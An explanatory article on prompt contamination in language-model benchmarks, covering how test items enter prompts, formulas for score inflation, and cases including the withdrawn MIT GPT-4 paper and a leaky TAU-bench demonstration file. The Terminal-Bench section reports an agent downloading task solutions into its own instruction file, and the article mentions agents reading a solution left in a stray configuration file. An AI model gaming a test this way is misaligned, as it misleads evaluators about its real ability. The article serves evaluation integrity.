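# Prompt contamination: benchmark test items in the prompts used to evaluate language models

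## What is prompt contamination, and how do test items get into a prompt?

Prompt contamination is the presence of test questions, or near-copies of them, in the prompt, which is the text that evaluators give a language model to continue. Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the real question to give the model a pattern to follow. When one of those examples is the test question itself, the prompt also contains the answer, and the model can answer correctly by copying it. *Questionable practices in machine learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists this practice under contamination.

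### Items, splits and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks for testing models. An item is one of these questions with its reference answer, and the target item is the one the model is being asked to answer. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two things this score can represent: benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on these particular items, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. People who quote a score mostly care about generalized accuracy, because the answers to the benchmark's own questions are already known.

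A model's score on a list of test items generalizes to the larger population of questions only if the items are new to the model. If the model has just received the solution to a question, a right answer may be evidence only of copying, not of skill. Dataset makers therefore usually divide their data into a training split to learn from, a validation (or development) split for trying out settings, and a test split reserved for the final score.

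For contamination, a test item is any item in the split being scored, whatever that split is called. A harness is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the score. One such program, lm-evaluation-harness, scores on the test split if there is one and on the validation split otherwise, according to its guide *your first task*. When a benchmark has no test split, its validation items are therefore the ones that can contaminate a prompt.

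The solved examples in a prompt are called demonstrations, or "shots", and k is their number. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a prompt with k questions and their answers, followed by one question without an answer. The prompt does not change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is still a common way to test base models, which have had only their initial training on text (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026).

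Demonstrations can legitimately raise a score. LAMBADA, one of the GPT-3 benchmarks, asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no demonstrations and 86.4% with several in a fill-in-the-blank format. According to Brown and colleagues, the examples let the model infer that the answer should be exactly one word. Such demonstrations show the form of the task, and any item from outside the test can do that.

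### One prompt, clean and contaminated

Here is an invented prompt with k = 2. The last line is the target item.

```
Work out how many are left.

A train has 8 coaches of 40 seats, and passengers fill 290.  → 30
A school buys 15 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 200.      → 160
A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50.       →
```

To get 22, the model has to multiply and then subtract. Now suppose that whoever assembled the demonstrations took one of them from the test split:

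```
Work out how many are left.

A train has 8 coaches of 40 seats, and passengers fill 290.  → 30
A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50.       → 22
A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50.       →
```

The last line repeats the line above it, so a model can produce 22 by continuing the pattern, without doing any arithmetic. In both cases the output matches the reference answer and the harness marks it correct, so the two results look identical in the final table. Evaluators want the clean score, which is what the same model would get if no prompt contained test items or near-copies of them.

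### Three degrees of contamination

The baker prompt is an example of the most direct degree of contamination, in which the target item appears with its answer. Repeating the question without its answer would add little, because the question is already in the prompt.

A near-copy differs from the target only in wording, numbers or small details. If only the wording changes ("six trays hold a dozen rolls apiece, and the baker sells fifty"), the answer stays the same. If a number changes, say to 7 trays, the demonstration's answer becomes 34. A model that copied that answer would be wrong, but it could still follow the method step by step. Near-copies can be hard to detect automatically. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports finding Chinese translations of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 while cleaning training data for a family of Nvidia models. Some had been altered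 to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, and the translations shared almost no runs of words with the originals. The data also contained a well-known travel puzzle with 50 metres in place of 500. These copies were in training data, but the same kind could appear in a set of demonstrations.

There is no sharp boundary between a near-copy and an ordinary example. Even in the clean prompt above, the train and pencil problems require the same two operations as the baker problem, which makes them useful demonstrations.

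In the mildest form of prompt contamination, the prompt contains other test items but not the one being tested. Evaluators sometimes do this on purpose. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. In one experiment, they gave the model solved problems from the benchmark, always excluding the current one, to simulate a model that had seen every other problem in the set. GPT-4's solve rate rose from 8.7% to 14.3%.

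Such a design doesn't leak the answer to any target, and it can reasonably be defended as a study of how models use past experience. But the model that scored 14.3% was given worked solutions from the same competition, so comparing its score with that of a model without them would be a mistake.

### A fixed demonstration file

In the simplest case, someone saves a few solved examples in a text file, and the evaluation harness pastes the file into every prompt. The examples may come from the benchmark itself, which is often the nearest source of solved items. If the harness then scores the model on the whole benchmark, the model is tested on some questions whose answers are in the prompt.

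If the file included in every prompt holds m of a benchmark's n items, then m prompts contain the answer to their target item, and the other n − m contain test items other than their target. The operators of a Princeton University leaderboard withdrew an agent's results because of such a file, according to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*.

### Random draws from the scored split

Many harnesses draw fresh demonstrations for each item. Brown and colleagues normally drew theirs at random from a task's training set. LAMBADA and StoryCloze had no suitable training set, so they drew demonstrations from the development set and scored on the separate test set. The Winograd benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, came as a single dataset, so they drew demonstrations from the same data they used for scoring.

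Evaluators can also leave demonstrations out of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Understand Context?* (2024), which compares models on several language tasks, used no demonstrations for the Winograd set WSC273 because that set has no training or validation split to draw them from.

Evaluation software can draw demonstrations from the test items without the user choosing this. According to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, the function that supplies demonstrations takes them from a designated few-shot split or from the evaluation split. If it uses the evaluation split, the item being tested can appear as a demonstration in its own prompt unless the code excludes it. Without that exclusion, if the harness draws k demonstrations at random from n items without repeats, the chance that a given prompt contains its own test item is k/n. With 10 demonstrations and 250 items, that is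 4%. Over a full run, the expected number of such prompts is n × k/n = k, whatever the size of the benchmark.

Leave-one-out selection keeps a test item from appearing among its own examples by drawing them from the test set but skipping that item. A function in MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* does this by passing over the current item's position in the dataset. A duplicate or near-copy at another position could still be selected, and the examples would still be test items.

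### Similarity retrieval

Instead of drawing at random, a harness can look for the demonstrations that most resemble the target. The set it searches is the demonstration pool. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the general rule. For a target question $x_q$ and a pool $\mathcal{D}$ of questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the demonstrations are the K entries with the highest score on some function $s$:

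$$C_q = \text{TopK}_{(x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{D}} \; s(x_q, x_i)$$

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a common version, in which an embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

If the pool contains the target, the target and its copy have the same vector, so the angle between them is zero and their cosine is 1, the highest possible value. Another entry can tie with the copy but can't outrank it. Similarity retrieval therefore exposes practically every target, even at k = 1, whereas random drawing exposes about k targets per run.

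*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) tested GPT-3 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, using demonstrations retrieved from a different dataset. GPT-3 scored 92.0%. A baseline with no language model, which took a majority vote among the labels of the nearest examples, scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing. If that dataset had contained the test reviews, the baseline would have scored 100% using only the single nearest example, and GPT-3 could have matched it by copying labels from its prompt.

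A pool can come to include the test set by accident. tianpan.co's *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* (2026) describes a team that kept two hundred labelled examples in one file for testing its product. When the team later added retrieval to its prompts, the test file was its only source of solved examples. The harness then read each question from the file, and the retriever searched the same file for the closest match. The post names no team and offers no data, so it is more useful as an explanation of the mechanism than as a documented case.

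Excluding the target from the pool is a weaker safeguard with retrieval than with random draws, because a retriever selects the items most similar to the target and will probably rank any near-copy first. A multilingual embedding model might even retrieve a translated copy that a word-overlap filter missed.

### Instruction and memory files

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. Many scaffolds load saved text into the prompt at the start of a task, such as an instruction file (often named AGENTS.md) or notes from earlier work. This text may not look like a list of demonstrations, and someone who checks only the few-shot examples would miss any test items in it.

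Test material could get into such a file in several ways. A developer might debug the agent on benchmark tasks and write down what worked. An agent with lasting memory might attempt the same task several times and carry its notes from one attempt to the next. An agent might also fetch a solution from the internet and write it into the file. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, reports that one entrant did this.

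A scaffold that loads an instruction file shows its contents to the model automatically, but the model sees other files in the environment only if the agent opens them. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had opened a configuration file left in the test environment by accident and found the solution to a cybersecurity task in it.

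### Related problems

Training contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Like prompt contamination, it can raise scores above what the model would get on unseen data, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns. The two can look alike in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that base models wrote out other test questions with their correct answers, and it attributes this to training only because those items appeared nowhere in the input. An evaluator can fix prompt contamination, but not training contamination, by replacing the prompt and rerunning the test.

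Task contamination is broader. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, define it as the inclusion of a task's training examples in a model's pre-training data, which means a "few-shot" test is no longer few-shot. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. It is acceptable, however, to put the same training examples in the prompt as demonstrations.

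Evaluators can also overfit the wording of a prompt to the test set. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), Silver deliberately reworded prompts for ten planning tasks, and the same model scored 80% with one version and 30% with another. Choosing which wording to keep based on such scores leaks information about the test set into the prompt, even if the prompt contains no test item.

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds the test question and its answer online during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that this happened on about 3% of questions across three benchmarks, through copies of the datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face. The agent's search adds the answer to a prompt that was clean at the start. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) also counts milder leaks, such as a page that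 reveals a question's source without its answer.

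## How much can it raise a score?

The size of the effect depends on how many test items have their own answer in the prompt and how much the model gains from seeing it. For exact copies, a short formula gives the size. The effect of near-copies and other test items is harder to predict. In experiments, they have helped some models, made little difference to others and misled others.

### The arithmetic of exact copies

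Suppose that a share $q$ of the items have their own answer in the prompt. On those items, let $a$ be the model's accuracy with a clean prompt and $c$ its accuracy with the answer shown. Let $b$ be its accuracy on all the other items. The clean score is $(1-q)b + qa$ and the contaminated score is $(1-q)b + qc$, so the difference is

$$\text{rise in score} = q(c - a)$$

If $k$ of the $N$ test items are used as demonstrations, $q$ is $k/N$. This is exact for a fixed file and holds on average for random draws that do not exclude the target. The table gives the rise in score with five demonstrations for a model that normally gets half the items right ($a = 0.5$) but always copies an answer that is in its prompt ($c = 1$).

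| Items in the test (N) | Share with answer shown (q) | Rise in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.125 points | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 2.5% | 1.25 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10% | 5 points | 7.1 points |

The standard error, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$, is the typical distance between a score and the model's accuracy over the population of similar questions. It reflects luck in which questions the test includes and in how the model answers them. Brown and colleagues estimated it at 1.2 points for a test of 1,500 items.

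In every row the rise is smaller than the standard error. As the test grows, the rise shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With these values of $a$ and $c$, the two are equal when $N = k^2$, which is 25 items for five demonstrations and 100 items for ten.

A rise smaller than the standard error can still matter because it is a bias. Evaluators can reduce random variation in a model's answers by running the test several times, and variation from the choice of questions by adding new ones, but repeating a contaminated test does not reduce the bias. A fixed file exposes the same items on every run. Random draws expose different items, but about $k$ of them each time, and if the model copies correctly, each one can only raise the score. After a hundred runs of the 50-item test, the average would still be about 5 points too high.

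The bias also affects comparisons between models. If only one of two models had a contaminated prompt, the difference between their scores changes by the full amount of the rise. If both had the same contaminated prompt and copied perfectly, the weaker model gains more, because it would have got more of the contaminated items wrong. The gap between them is then multiplied by $1-q$.

If similarity retrieval does not exclude the target, $q$ is 1 and the score is $c$. The model in the table would gain 50 points and score 100% on a test of any size, and a much better model would also score 100%.

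In practice $c$ may be below 1, because a model can fail to use the copy or give its answer in the wrong format. The possible gain also shrinks as $a$ rises. Showing an answer adds at most 0.03 of an item on average on a benchmark where models already score 97%, but can add 0.91 on one where they score 9%.

### GPT-3 and the Winograd pairs

The Winograd test of GPT-3 provides real numbers for the formula. Brown and colleagues drew seven demonstrations per prompt from the same 273 items they used for scoring, and they do not state whether they excluded the item being tested. GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no demonstrations, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with seven.

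If they did not exclude it, $q$ was about 2.6% in the seven-demonstration test. With $a = 0.883$, perfect copying would have added 0.3 points, or less than one item. The best and worst of the three scores differ by only four items, well within the noise for a test of this size. Even in the worst case, exact copies had almost no effect on the published result.

Most Winograd items come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy; with "small" instead of "big", "it" is the suitcase. A random draw includes the target's twin about as often as it includes the target, so about seven prompts per run would contain the twin. A model that copied the twin's answer would be wrong, and if GPT-3 had done this every time, it would have lost about 2.3 points. Leave-one-out selection removes the target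 but not its twin, so it could lower a score on a benchmark like this below the clean score.

### Near-copies can help or mislead

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of near-copies. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and had PhD students write two altered versions of each. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so copying the original answer never works. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one.

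In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three of them, chosen at random, are in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the task is to find the probability that the second sits next to both the first and the third. The answer is 1/36.

The researchers then gave models the original problem and its solution as a single demonstration. This improved the scores of nearly all models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the large commercial models solved 24–40% of the problems they had previously got wrong, and smaller open models solved 2–15%. But models also got many problems wrong that they had previously solved, because they followed the original solution where it no longer applied. For most models the net gain was under 5%.

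A retriever would find these near-copies easily. Huang and colleagues used an embedding model to search the 279 original problems, with each altered problem as the query. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones. Excluding the target would therefore do little to keep such copies out of a prompt.

An earlier experiment found less benefit. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. For a harder set, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini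 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

They then replaced the usual demonstrations with eight solved variants of the target question, which showed exactly the steps needed but left out the misleading clause. Some models' scores on the harder set stayed within the standard deviation of their earlier results. Others did much better, although they were weaker on the ordinary questions. The result shows that near-copies in the prompt don't always raise a score much, but the models date from 2024 or before, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would gain.

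For near-copies, $c$ can be higher or lower than $a$, so an evaluator who finds some in a prompt cannot tell from the overlap alone how much the score changed or in which direction.

### Other test items in the prompt

The formula counts only items whose own answer is in the prompt. If the other test items in a prompt change the model's accuracy by an average of $h$ on the remaining questions, the full effect is

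$$q(c-a) + (1-q)h$$

The olympiad programming experiment by Shi and colleagues gives an idea of how large $h$ can be. They excluded the current problem, so $q$ was zero, but retrieving two other solved problems still raised GPT-4's solve rate by 5.6 points. They also combined retrieval with self-reflection, in which the model is given its program's results on sample tests and revises the program up to three times. This raised GPT-4's solve rate to 20.2%, compared with 12.4% for self-reflection alone.

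GPT-3.5, a weaker model, went from 0.6% to 5.5% with retrieval and to 8.8% with both methods. That is about the same as GPT-4's 8.7% with neither.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from contamination, because solved olympiad problems from outside the benchmark might have helped just as much. The fairest comparison would use equally similar problems from elsewhere. The experiment also tested retrieval from a programming textbook, which raised GPT-4's score only to 10.3%, but textbook chapters are not worked solutions to contest problems. The result also applies only to code that excludes the current problem, which anyone reusing the method has to check in their own version.

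*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) offers a parallel from training, using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, split into two halves of 125 items. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data in which 5% of the examples were reworded copies of items from the first half. All three scored higher on the second half than they did after clean fine-tuning, although the data contained no copies of those items. However, one comparison showed no difference after five passes through the data, and part of the later gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. A few demonstrations in a prompt also influence a model much less than fine-tuning does. But items in one benchmark often share a style and a set of methods, so seeing some of them can help a model with the others.

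Even a small indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. When five demonstrations are exact copies of items in a 2,000-item test, the direct effect in the table is 0.125 points. If those demonstrations also raised the model's score on the other 1,995 items by 0.25 points more than clean demonstrations would have, the indirect effect would be twice as large.

### Models that also trained on the test

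A model may already have trained on the test items in its prompt. The prompt then adds less to the score, because training has already raised $a$.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on test items can raise a score. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of each of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while a version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. If training on the test raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, a contaminated prompt with $q = 0.1$ adds 2 points to the trained model's score, compared with 5 points for the original model.

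Other test items in the prompt may even hurt a model that was trained on the benchmark. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured the probability that a model assigned to the text of an item, first alone and then preceded by other items from the same dataset. The extra items usually raised this probability on datasets the model had not trained on, but often lowered it on datasets it had.

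Their detection method, CoDeC, uses this difference to score contamination as the share of items on which confidence falls. Across 13 models, it separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that a model that has memorized a dataset has already learned its style and format, so more examples add little. The familiar text may also interfere with the model's recall of the target.

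For a model contaminated in both ways, $h$ could therefore be zero or negative. An evaluator might add test items to a prompt, see no improvement and wrongly conclude there was no contamination. GPT-3's results fit this pattern. Brown and colleagues found 132 Winograd items in its training data, and demonstrations did not clearly raise its score on that benchmark. On Winogrande, a harder benchmark of the same type, several demonstrations raised the score from 70.2% to 77.7%. But GPT-3 already scored close to 90% on Winograd, so it also had less room to improve there.

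CoDeC measures a model's confidence in a text, not its accuracy on a question. It always leaves the target out of the prompt, so its results give no reason to expect a low $c$. A model that trained on a test item can presumably still copy the answer from a prompt that contains it.

### Does partial overlap make a result invalid?

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who compare AI agents on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, write that "even partial overlap invalidates results". They withdrew the agent whose demonstration file contained test tasks.

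Copied test items do not always raise a score enough to matter. If the prompts contain exact copies of five items from a 2,000-item test, the copies can directly raise the score by at most 0.25 percentage points, and only if the model would otherwise have got all five wrong. With a standard error of about 1 point, few sensible conclusions would depend on a difference that small.

The strict rule makes more sense when nobody knows $q$. An evaluator who saved only the final scores can't count the affected prompts. Someone who finds five exact copies in a file may have missed several reworded ones. If the harness used similarity retrieval, $q$ could be anything up to 1.

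Another reason for strictness is that test items in a prompt can hint at the answers to other questions. When a fixed file contains test items, every prompt in the run contains them. Removing those items from the score corrects the direct effect, but they were still in the prompts for all the other questions.

The rule is also easier to defend for small tests, which are common for agents because each task is expensive to run. The leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, has only 50 tasks, so putting five of them in the prompt with their solutions could raise a score by up to 10 points. The differences people want to measure are often smaller. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, for example, Kapoor and colleagues report 30% for GPT-5 and 27% for the cheaper o4-mini. They could afford only one run for most of their evaluations.

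The alternative is to correct the score. If the evaluator has saved the prompts, the easiest correction is to drop the affected items and calculate accuracy on the rest. In the 50-item example, this leaves 45 items and increases the standard error only from 7.1 to 7.5 points. Dropping items works best when the prompt examples are drawn at random, because chance then decides which items to drop. The items in a fixed file may be unusual, for instance if someone chose them for being clear and easy.

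Brown and colleagues tested for the effect of training contamination by removing every item that overlapped with GPT-3's training data and scoring the model again on the rest. On most benchmarks the score hardly changed. On Winograd they flagged 45% of the items and found a 2.6% lower score on the rest, so they published the original result with an asterisk. Where almost the whole benchmark was in the training data, they published no result. They warned that the remaining items may be easier or harder than the full set, which would distort the comparison.

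If only the number of affected items is known, an evaluator can still estimate the clean score. Assuming that the affected items are as hard as the others, and that $S$ is the contaminated score, rearranging the formula gives

$$a = \frac{S - qc}{1-q}$$

With $S = 0.55$, $q = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, this gives the original 0.5. The estimate depends on a guess about $c$ and ignores indirect hints, so it is better for checking how much the contamination could matter than for publishing as a score.

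Rerunning avoids these assumptions. If the demonstrations were drawn at random, the evaluator can rerun only the affected items with new demonstrations, provided that other test items are acceptable in the prompts. If the demonstrations came from a fixed file, the evaluator has to rerun the whole test with demonstrations from outside the test set. Rerunning is cheap for short questions but not always for agents. The average cost of one evaluation on the leaderboard ranged from $13 to more than $450, depending on the benchmark.

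If similarity retrieval failed to exclude the target, every item is affected. Dropping the affected items leaves an empty test, and the formula above divides by zero. The strict view is right in this case, and only a new run can produce a valid score.

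## Where has it been found, and how common is it?

Researchers have found test items in the prompts behind a widely shared GPT-4 result, in an agent distributed with its own benchmark, and in some entries to a public leaderboard. Nobody has measured how much the leaked items raised the scores in these cases. The number of other evaluations with the same fault is also unknown, because finding it usually requires the prompts, which many published results don't include.

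### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could solve every question in a test drawn from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 questions with solutions from problem sets and exams, and tested models on 288 that did not rely on images.

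GPT-4 first answered each question without demonstrations. A second call to GPT-4 then graded the answer against the reference solution. If the grade was "wrong", the researchers tried other methods in turn: adding three solved questions to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, having the model criticize and revise its answer, and telling it to answer as various experts in the subject. They reported these cumulative results:

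| Method | Questions solved | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 90% | |
| Adding demonstrations | 93% | 3 points |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 2 points |
| Adding self-critique | 97% | 2 points |
| Adding experts | 100% | 3 points |

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, write that they doubted the paper's method and dataset within two hours. They found that at least 10 of the 288 questions could not be answered from the information given, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!* (2023). One question was described as a variation on "problem 2", which was missing. Another needed access to a live computer terminal, and a third was a statement with no question in it.

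Ten of the 288 questions were unanswerable, so a correctly graded model without access to the answers could hardly score above 278, or 96.5%. A score of 100% therefore meant that the model was getting the answers from somewhere or that the grading was wrong, and the students found evidence of both.

The answers were in the demonstrations. The researchers had chosen these by similarity retrieval, using OpenAI's embeddings and cosine similarity. The students wrote a short script to compare each question $q$ with its three demonstration questions $d_1, d_2, d_3$. If $L(q, d_j)$ is the length of the longest run of characters that two questions share, and vertical bars stand for the length of a question, the script calculated

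$$\text{overlap}(q) = \max_{j} \frac{L(q, d_j)}{\min(|q|, |d_j|)}$$

新智元 reports that many questions had a very high overlap with one of their demonstrations, and that some demonstrations matched the target question word for word, which gives an overlap of 1. The test set also contained 14 duplicated questions that were identical or differed by only a few characters, so excluding the target question from the demonstrations would not have been enough to prevent this overlap.

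The overlap measure does not give an exact count of leaked answers. Many of the course questions have several parts. The introductory machine learning course, for example, supplied 114 questions with 619 parts. If two parts share a long introduction but require different answers, the script can report a high overlap even though neither solution answers the other part. The students concluded that a "significant portion" of the test was contaminated.

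### How much of the MIT result came from the prompts?

The published scores limit how much the demonstrations could have affected the result. By its own grading, GPT-4 had already solved about 259 questions before any demonstration entered a prompt. If the researchers applied the methods in the order they described, the leaked solutions could have changed the result on only the other 29 or so, which is at most 10 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the other methods.

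But the starting figure of 90% is doubtful. Chowdhuri and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4 again without demonstrations and graded the answers by hand, with help from volunteers who had PhD-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. The group called these grades provisional because it had not yet double-checked them. With 96 answers, the standard error is about 5 points, so if these questions are typical, chance is unlikely to explain the gap from 90%.

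The leaked answers cannot explain most of the 42-point gap between 100% and 58%, because 32 of those points separate two scores obtained without demonstrations. Lenient grading is the most likely explanation for those 32 points. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and a model that misinterprets a technical question when answering it may misinterpret it again when grading.

The published code had another error, which swapped the question and the expert's name in the prompts without demonstrations. As a result, GPT-4 was asked to answer the expert's name instead of the question. This seems more likely to lower a score than to raise it.

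Repeated attempts also helped. The code consulted three experts per question and allowed up to five graded answers from each, or 15 in all. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test. With four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or about 99%. A model's repeated answers vary less than random guesses, so the real benefit was probably smaller.

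The grades also affected later prompts. If an answer was graded incorrect, one of the follow-up prompts asked GPT-4 for feedback on "the following incorrect answer". That prompt therefore contained information from the answer key, even when no demonstration included the solution.

None of this rules out that GPT-4 could have passed the courses, and the students did not argue that it couldn't. Measuring the effect of the demonstrations would require running the same questions with clean and contaminated prompts, allowing one attempt per question with each prompt, and having people grade both sets of answers.

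### Withdrawal of the MIT paper

Three of the paper's co-authors, MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement about it on 24 June 2023. According to the excerpts in Wccftech (2023), they wrote that Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, although he knew of problems that needed correcting. They ended by saying that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree.

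Solar-Lezama later said that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023) reports this in a summary of a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article.

Drori withdrew the paper on the day of the statement. In his withdrawal notice, he cited the lack of permission to release the data and a model fine-tuned on them. He did not mention the leaked answers, so readers can't tell from the formal record that the score was unreliable. The abstract, with its claim of a perfect solve rate, is still online.

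### The TAU-bench few-shot agent

TAU-bench, a test of customer service agents, had a leak, though no implausible score drew attention to it. In the airline version, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent must talk to the customer and carry out the request with the airline's booking tools. The official repository includes a few-shot agent, which loads demonstrations from a file into its prompts.

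Kapoor and colleagues ran this agent with several models for their leaderboard, at a cost of about $1,000. They then checked the logs for shortcuts and reliability failures with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search agent transcripts for specified kinds of behaviour. In doing so, they found that the demonstration file contained examples from the test set.

The researchers believe that without the log analysis they might have published inflated scores. Anyone could also have found the fault by comparing the demonstration file with the test tasks before paying for a run. But the file came with the benchmark's official code, so users had little reason to suspect it.

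The team excluded all results from the few-shot agent. This also reduced their study of agent behaviour from 48 model-scaffold combinations to 36, and from 2,184 transcripts to 1,634. According to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*, the agent's scores were removed from the public leaderboard on 8 December 2025, and a tool-calling agent replaced it.

Kapoor and colleagues do not report how many test tasks were in the file or how much the scores rose. The airline test has 50 tasks, so each leaked one could directly add up to 2 percentage points. The top nine entries on the current leaderboard score between 44% and 56%, so six leaked tasks could have moved an entry from the lowest of these scores to the highest.

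Faults in the benchmark could have made the effect larger. According to *Benchmark*, a page about the original airline test on the Princeton leaderboard's website, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly will usually fail, but one that has seen a demonstration matching the key could pass by repeating it. If the file contained any such tasks, each would raise the score by close to the maximum of 2 points.

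The leak does not affect every published TAU-bench score. The README of Sierra Research's *tau-bench* repository lists results for tool-calling agents, which are separate from the few-shot agent. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the developers have since marked the original repository as outdated. In March 2026 they released τ³-bench, a successor with corrected tasks. It is unclear whether they replied to the report of the leak or fixed the demonstration file.

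### Terminal-Bench 2.0

On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, one entrant's agent added solutions to its own prompt during the test. The benchmark is public and agents have internet access, so they can sometimes find a task's solution online. This agent starts by creating an instruction file for itself. According to Terminal-Bench, in several trials it downloaded the solution and put it in this file. The leaderboard's operators changed the scores of those trials to zero.

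In the TAU-bench demonstration leak, the file held test items before the run started, and the agent's code put them into the prompt whether or not the model looked for them. On Terminal-Bench, the agent found the solution by searching. This was search-time contamination at first, and it became prompt contamination when the agent saved the solution in its instructions.

The damage is also easier to isolate than with a fixed demonstration file. If an agent writes a new instruction file for each task, a downloaded solution ends up only in that task's prompts, and evaluators can identify the affected trials from the log.

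Setting those trials to zero penalizes the agent but does not recover the clean score, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks unaided. In the earlier formula, the new score is too low by $qa$. If 10% of the trials were affected and the agent would have solved half of them, the published score would be 5 points below the clean one. The operators' choice still makes sense for a leaderboard, because partial credit for downloaded solutions would reward entrants for letting their agents search for them.

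The operators consider changing the benchmark to help an agent, or giving the agent information about specific tasks, to be cheating, which is a more serious offence. They removed one submission because its program contained encrypted solutions, and the company behind it later apologized. They removed another because it uploaded the tests for each task along with the agent. The submitter said this was an accident, and the operators invited it to resubmit.

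These two cases may not be prompt contamination, because the hidden material may never have reached the model. Tests also reveal less than a worked solution, although they can show exactly what an output must contain.

These are the operators' descriptions of the incidents, and an entrant might dispute the details. The operators now require a log for every passing trial, so future disputes should be easier to settle.

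### How common is prompt contamination?

The rate is unknown. The cases above cannot supply one, because nobody has recorded how many evaluations people checked without finding a leak.

Of the studies covered here, the log study by Kapoor and colleagues comes closest to a sample. They examined one or more agents on each of four benchmarks and found test items in the demonstrations for one benchmark. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 80%. The sample was not random, and the agents on the other three benchmarks may have had no demonstrations that could contain test items, since their descriptions do not mention any.

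The rate a survey finds would also depend, perhaps greatly, on how it defines prompt contamination. For its olympiad programming test, the same leaderboard uses the retrieval agent designed by Shi and colleagues, who gave it every solved problem in the benchmark except the one it was solving. A survey of all prompts containing test items would count this design, but a survey of leaked target answers would not.

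Researchers have studied the prevalence of training contamination much more closely than that of prompt contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded copies of items from major reasoning benchmarks. The paper's web version, *Soft contamination*, describes a large field of research that began with searches for word-for-word copies.

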